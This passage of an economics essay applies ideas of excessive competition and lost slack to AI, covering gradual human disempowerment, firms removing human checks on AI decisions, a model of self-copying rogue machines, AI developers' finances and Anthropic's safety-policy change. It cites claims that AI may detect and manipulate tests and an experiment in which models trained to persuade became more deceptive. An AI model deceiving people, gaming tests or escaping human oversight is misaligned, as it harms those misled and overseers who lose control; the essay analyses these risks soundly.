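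So firms raise the bonus for anyone who claims to be talented. With effort costs of a simple form, the bonus might have to rise to 80%. The talented trader now gets $24,000 of the extra money through his bonus, leaving only $6,000 to attract impostors. An ordinary trader who took this contract would gain that $6,000 but lose the same amount because the bonus would push him to trade too much and do too little of everything else, so he has no reason to take it. The talented trader also loses $6,000 this way, because only a bonus that high separates him from the others. Ordinary traders keep the efficient 50% bonus.

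If B is the value of a unit of measured output, y the competitive bonus per unit and D the difference in talent, the loss per talented worker is (B − y) × D. Since y always lies between the efficient bonus and B, the loss in the example cannot exceed $15,000 a year, however hard firms compete. This counts only losses to firms and workers. Bénabou and Tirole note that neglected risks may also hurt outsiders, such as taxpayers who have to rescue a bank.

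A single dominant employer makes the opposite mistake by setting the bonus for ordinary workers too low. Talented workers then gain less by passing themselves off as ordinary, so the employer can pay them less. As workers find it easier to change jobs, total welfare therefore rises at first and then falls. Perfect competition can be worse than a single employer. If one in five traders in the example is talented, competition costs an average of $1,200 per trader, compared with about $170 under a single employer who hires both kinds.

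The model supports the idea that competition crowds out what nobody measures, but not that it destroys all value. Effort on the unmeasured task falls but need not reach zero. The result also depends on employers being unable to see who is talented. If they could, competition would change salaries but leave the bonus at 50%. And if there were only the measured task, competition would always give the best outcome. A cap on bonuses can restore the best outcome in the model, unless firms start to attract talent with perks that waste even more.

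### Friction

Mowshowitz argues that so much value survives because real competition is nowhere near perfect. In *Imperfect Competition*, he describes New York farmers' markets where people pay more than they would at a supermarket a few blocks away. The cider differs from batch to batch, so customers have to taste it, and they become loyal to growers they like. The farmers don't know the most profitable price and have no boss to make them find out. A farmer who loves plum tomatoes will grow them even if another crop would pay better. A good grower can survive despite being a poor salesman, because few of his rivals are good at everything.

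Supermarkets are closer to perfect competition, since they sell identical packages and their owners mostly want to make money. But Mowshowitz found the same butter for $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 at three shops within a few blocks. Shoppers care about distance, want to buy everything in one trip and cannot remember every price. Still, he notes that people used to shop mostly at markets like the farmers' market and now shop mostly at supermarkets. Cheaper transport and better information could reduce the remaining frictions.

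Long asked whether it would really be bad if people could buy food from anywhere and know exactly what was in it. Mowshowitz agreed that frictions normally make markets less efficient, but argued that some kinds of value could not exist without inefficiency. In his own account of buying a car, however, dealers mislead and wear down their customers, many of whom knowingly give up hundreds or thousands of dollars to get the process over with. Friction lets a farmer grow the tomatoes he loves, but it also lets a dealer overcharge, so whether it does any good depends on who gets the slack and what they do with it.

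Frictions may also stop helping if people expect them to disappear. Mowshowitz compares this to a game in which two players can cooperate or cheat for a known number of rounds. Each expects the other to cheat in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Likewise, a shopkeeper who is sure ruthless competition is coming may stop looking after his reputation now. Mowshowitz thinks such expectations often do more harm than perfect competition itself.

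### Shocks

People under extreme pressure neglect things that pay off slowly, such as children, infrastructure and honest dealing. Mowshowitz argues that a society or company like this cannot last, because it has no reserves when something unexpected eventually happens, so it collapses and others take its place. He therefore worries about attempts to protect failing institutions, which spare people pain now but keep the worst systems going. He also admits that shocks might stop in a static and technologically advanced future, and calls this a huge problem that he leaves aside.

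A thought experiment in Alexander's *Studies On Slack* suggests that shocks protect slack less reliably. On an imaginary planet, a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield, but animals with shields need 1% more food. Between flares, animals without shields do slightly better and take over. If shielded animals have 1% fewer offspring as a result, a population that starts out half shielded will still be 38% shielded after 50 generations, but after 1,000 only about one animal in 23,000 will have a shield. Shocks therefore preserve reserves only if they come often enough that the reserves haven't already disappeared.

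Collapse is also a terrible way to preserve anything, because it kills or ruins many of the people it is supposed to help. Long remarked that destroying orchards from time to time is bad.

### A middle level of competition

Alexander's main example in the same essay is of animals that could evolve eyes in three stages. Each stage requires 1% more food, and the eye is useless until all three are complete. Under intense competition, animals with only the first part die out, so eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, a few such lineages survive long enough to develop the rest, and the remaining competition then spreads the finished eye.

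He sees the same pattern in the car industry, although he says he is no expert on it. After the Second World War, Japan used high tariffs to protect its carmakers while they developed better ways of working. American tariffs were low enough for the improved cars to sell in the United States, which eventually forced American companies to copy the methods. Monopolies can provide similar protection. Bell Labs invented the transistor while its parent company faced little competition, and Xerox's research centre developed much of the modern personal computer. But Xerox was not the first to bring such a computer to market, perhaps because it was under too little pressure.

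If one animal or firm chose to compete less, its rivals would overtake it. Alexander's solution is competition at two levels, in which groups compete and set rules that restrain competition among their own members. A university that gives good researchers tenure lets them spend ten years on a hard problem without losing their jobs to colleagues who publish quick, forgettable papers. If tenure produces better research, universities that offer it should do better than those that don't. Investors can also supply slack by paying an inventor to work for ten years on something that earns nothing until it is finished.

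These arrangements protect things that eventually help their owners win, such as eyes and better cars. They don't give the furniture maker a reason to keep the old employee. One reader of the essay pointed out that a selfish researcher with tenure would play video games, and a selfish monopolist would buy a yacht. More slack produces better science only if some of the scientists already want to do good science.

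## Applying the idea to AI companies and an AI economy

Mowshowitz now writes mostly about AI, but he does not seem to have called any AI market super-perfect in his posts since 2023. The link between AI and super-perfect competition comes from his arguments, and applying the concept to the companies that build AI is a further inference. In 2019, *Moloch Hasn't Won* excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, from its optimism. Mowshowitz explains more of his reasoning in two posts from 2025.

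### Friction

Ordinary inconvenience helps keep competition imperfect, and AI removes a lot of it. In *Levels of Friction*, Mowshowitz ranks activities from 0 (automatic) to 6 (physically impossible). He argues that current AI moves many tasks from level 2 (allowed but annoying) to level 1 (legal and easy) or even 0. He mostly welcomes this, because most friction wastes time, but some systems only work because using them is a nuisance.

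When applying for a job was tedious, people applied for few jobs, so employers could read the applications they received. Mowshowitz writes that in software, AI-assisted applications now swamp the public portals, and applying through them doesn't work. Courts could have the same problem if AI makes it cheap to sue. AI will help defendants too, but he doesn't expect that to be enough. Shops can offer generous refunds partly because few people bother to claim them dishonestly.

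This differs from the loss of slack in his 2019 model. Suppose 40 people each spend three hours applying for a job. If AI cuts the time to three minutes and 2,000 people apply, they spend 100 hours in total instead of 120. The applicants are not sacrificing more than before, but the employer can no longer tell who really wants the job. If applicants then look for a more demanding way to stand out, such as a week of unpaid trial work, the situation becomes more like the competition between managers.

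Mowshowitz suggests replacing lost friction with a different kind, ideally a payment. A job applicant's fee goes to someone else, whereas nobody gains from an evening she spends filling in forms. He admits that charging people to apply for jobs can be socially unacceptable.

### Giving up control

His second post discusses *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling. At present, about 60% of American GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and therefore their power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies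 that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture.

In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks the case is even stronger than the paper makes it. He imagines that developers have solved what he calls Phase 1, getting AI to do what its users want. In Phase 2, people still have to stay in control of systems better than them at nearly everything. A company that has a manager check each decision is slower than a rival that lets its AI act alone. To keep up, the slower company gives its AI a goal, such as making the most money, and stops checking. Governments and individuals do the same, and soon people no longer make the decisions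 at any level.

Mowshowitz adds that present institutions often serve people badly but survive because there is "a ton of surplus that can be sacrificed". His argument implies that competition will use up this surplus, though he does not say so outright. As long as some is left, a company can keep its managers involved and still survive.

This reasoning is close to an argument Mowshowitz rejected in 2019, when he criticised the king who thought he had to accept any trade that made him stronger. Suppose a company with sales of $100 million makes $10 million more than its owners could earn elsewhere, and spends $3 million on people who check its AI's decisions. If a rival drops its checkers and cuts prices by 3%, the company can match the cut and still be $7 million ahead. But if checking means the company takes a week to do what rivals do in an hour, human control might cost it $40 million,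 which it can't afford. Mowshowitz expects AI's advantage to keep growing, so his two positions are consistent. But his conclusion depends on how much human control will cost, and he gives no estimate.

Mowshowitz quotes a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, who was "very far from convinced". Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. He also saw no real argument that a critical mass of AIs would collude against people, since AIs in China and those in America are unlikely to collude much with each other. He thought lasting checks and balances were far more likely.

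Mowshowitz answered that no single group was ever in charge, but that human choices together shaped what happened, because every system needed people to work and fight for it and was at risk if they rebelled. He also pointed out that the paper does not assume collusion. He thinks competition between AIs makes things worse, because then no AI is in charge either, and none can protect people from the outcome. He compares people in that position to monkeys, who do not get what they want from checks and balances among humans.

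Mowshowitz is right that Cowen was answering a claim the paper does not make. But people can give up decisions and keep the income, as members of a pension fund do when they let others choose its investments. For people to end up with nothing, their ownership has to fail as well. Mowshowitz expects it to, because many owners will set their AIs up as independent agents and others will be owners only in name. This is a claim about law and politics as much as about competition, and he gives little argument for it.

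*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. People are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an AI that shares their aims might run things better and even increase people's effective control. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. This is convincing for an AI that understands everything its owner cares about and returns control when asked, but less so for one whose owner told it to maximise profit because rivals had done the same.

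Mowshowitz doubts most of the remedies in the paper. He would tax AI revenue and redistribute the money, but wonders how anyone will separate AI income from other income when people routinely act on AI advice. He thinks rules requiring human oversight would put a country at a disadvantage unless other countries adopted them too. He is more open to asking a well-aligned AI for a solution, provided nobody takes an irreversible step first.

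### Markets made of machines

Competition can also restrain machines that serve people badly. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) models an economy in which machines build more machines and the software in a few of them changes slightly. In this model, if humans can precisely understand and predict every AI system, market forces stop these rogue machines from spreading and production remains efficient.

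Transparency matters because people have to know what they are paying for. Suppose a normal machine does $100 worth of useful work a day, and a variant does $90 worth and spends the rest of its time making copies of itself. A factory owner who knows this will pay at most $90 a day for the variant, so nobody gains by building it. If he can't tell them apart, he will pay the same for both, and the variant may spread because it copies itself.

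Nobody understands current AI systems that well. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer Anthropic, warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Efficiency is also a modest standard. An economy is efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, which can be true even if a few people own everything.

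Two economists argue in *The AI Layoff Trap*, whose abstract appears in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI*, that firms may also automate more than is good for their own shareholders. Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by replacing a worker, but she then spends less, which costs all firms together $30,000 in profit. If there are ten equal firms, the one that replaces her bears only $3,000 of that loss and gains $7,000 overall. If each of the ten replaces a worker, each saves $10,000 and loses $30,000. With two firms, each would bear $15,000 of the loss from its own decision, so neither would replace anyone.

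This fits Alexander's Moloch better than most predictions about AI do, because even the owners lose and none of them can prevent it alone. It applies only if AI displaces people faster than they can find new work. If the worker soon gets another job at similar pay, her spending recovers.

### Do AI developers fit the definition?

Super-perfect competition requires interchangeable products, too much production, prices below the break-even point and some obstacle to leaving the market. The companies that build the most capable AI models look like a natural case because they are spending enormous sums to win a market that may not reward all of them, but that spending alone does not meet the definition.

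The products have become more alike. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and Vipra and Korinek (2024) described the competition as fierce. In 2026, the leaders are close together on Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's weekly ranking, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), gives Google's best model 1527 points, Meta's 1511 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 1503. Under the usual formula for such scores, Google's 24-point lead over Anthropic means winning about 53% of the votes between the two.

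Harder tasks separate the models more. On Artificial Analysis' index of difficult work, Claude Fable 5.2 (max) scores 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score about 62 and 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable and Astra have the same list price, but Fable produces so much text that a task on the index costs $26.54. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first on their own test but call it bad at software engineering. Unlike buyers of wheat, buyers of AI models therefore have reasons to prefer one to another.

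These differences may not last. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that prices will fall towards the cost of computing, because customers can switch models easily and rivals can copy a leading model by training a cheaper one on its answers. OpenAI charged 20% less for Astra than for its weaker predecessor, although that could reflect lower costs. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* predicts that developers will escape this pressure on prices by selling products built on their models, which customers will find harder to leave. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported in October that the lead over models anyone can download had grown from 3 points to 12, but it had just changed the tests in its index, so some of that increase may not be real.

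AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate it would earn $68 billion in a year, which would not cover the payments due. The plan therefore makes sense only if Anthropic expects to grow a great deal. In this it resembles Mowshowitz's firms, which pay to enter a market because they expect profits later. But his firms also expect competition to ease, while Anthropic might simply expect demand to grow, even if its competitors stay in the market.

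Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter after an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing. Revenue grew thirteenfold over the same months. The 85 firms in the earlier example lost money because they overproduced, whereas Anthropic returned to a loss while demand was still growing fast.

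The spending commitments could make it hard to leave the market later. Suppose a developer has contracted to pay $10 billion for computing next year, needs $3 billion for everything else, and could rent the computing to someone else for $6 billion. It needs $13 billion in revenue to break even. But closing would lose it $4 billion, so it is better off staying open with any revenue above $9 billion. If many developers were in trouble at once, spare computing might rent for only $1 billion, and the developer would then be better off staying open with any revenue above $4 billion.

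The developer owes these payments whether it stays or leaves, so they are not exit costs in Wentworth's sense. They are more like the machines that the 75 firms had already bought. How far they commit Anthropic depends on which contracts it can cancel or resell. For now, the market fits the part of the definition in which firms pay heavily to enter in the hope of later profit. It could come to fit the rest if demand fell short of everyone's expectations at the same time.

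### Safety as the thing given up

Critics of AI companies often say that competition makes them sacrifice safety. Their best recent example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In its new policy, Anthropic calls this a response to a "collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

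Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for any company alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", so slack would not have helped with that. Anthropic had introduced its existing safeguards at "reasonable costs", and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company is not lowering any of them.

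Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". This fits Mowshowitz's remark in *Perfect Competition* that expecting ruthless competition often does the damage before the competition arrives. It fits less well with the claim that firms have no choice, since Anthropic still had a choice when it acted.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz does not excuse the decision on these grounds. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there, though he prefers an open retreat now to a quiet one later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the policy always allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. Mowshowitz answers that the old wording reserved this for emergencies in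 which a rival had already gone ahead and Anthropic would add little to the risk. He expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, because a company known for caution has now endorsed the logic of the race.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to wait in some cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The first promise may seldom apply while the leading companies are a few points apart. Anthropic can make the second because it has so few serious competitors, whereas a wheat farmer who promised to match her rivals' standards would have to inspect thousands of farms.

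Anthropic also accepts some scrutiny that does not obviously help it compete. In certain circumstances, its policy requires that outside experts review its risk reports, with few or no redactions, and publish their criticisms. When the policy came out in February 2026, none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require such a review, though the company was running trials. In April, Anthropic gave the power to approve the reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

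Buyers might pay for safety too. A bank has good reason to pay extra for an assistant that won't leak its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Buyers can also pay to avoid only the harms they can see, just as workers can demand higher wages only for dangers they know about.

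An experiment by Batu El and James Zou, which Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* introduced in October 2025, suggests how easily an audience can reward the wrong thing. They had language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and trained them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. The models became more persuasive and less honest:

| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
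|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The training favoured whatever won, so nobody had to decide to deceive anyone. The figures are relative changes, so the large one for social media may start from a low level. The audience also consisted of language models, whereas real customers who catch a seller lying may not come back. A company that checks for honesty could refuse to use the more persuasive version if it has enough slack to lose a few per cent of its sales.
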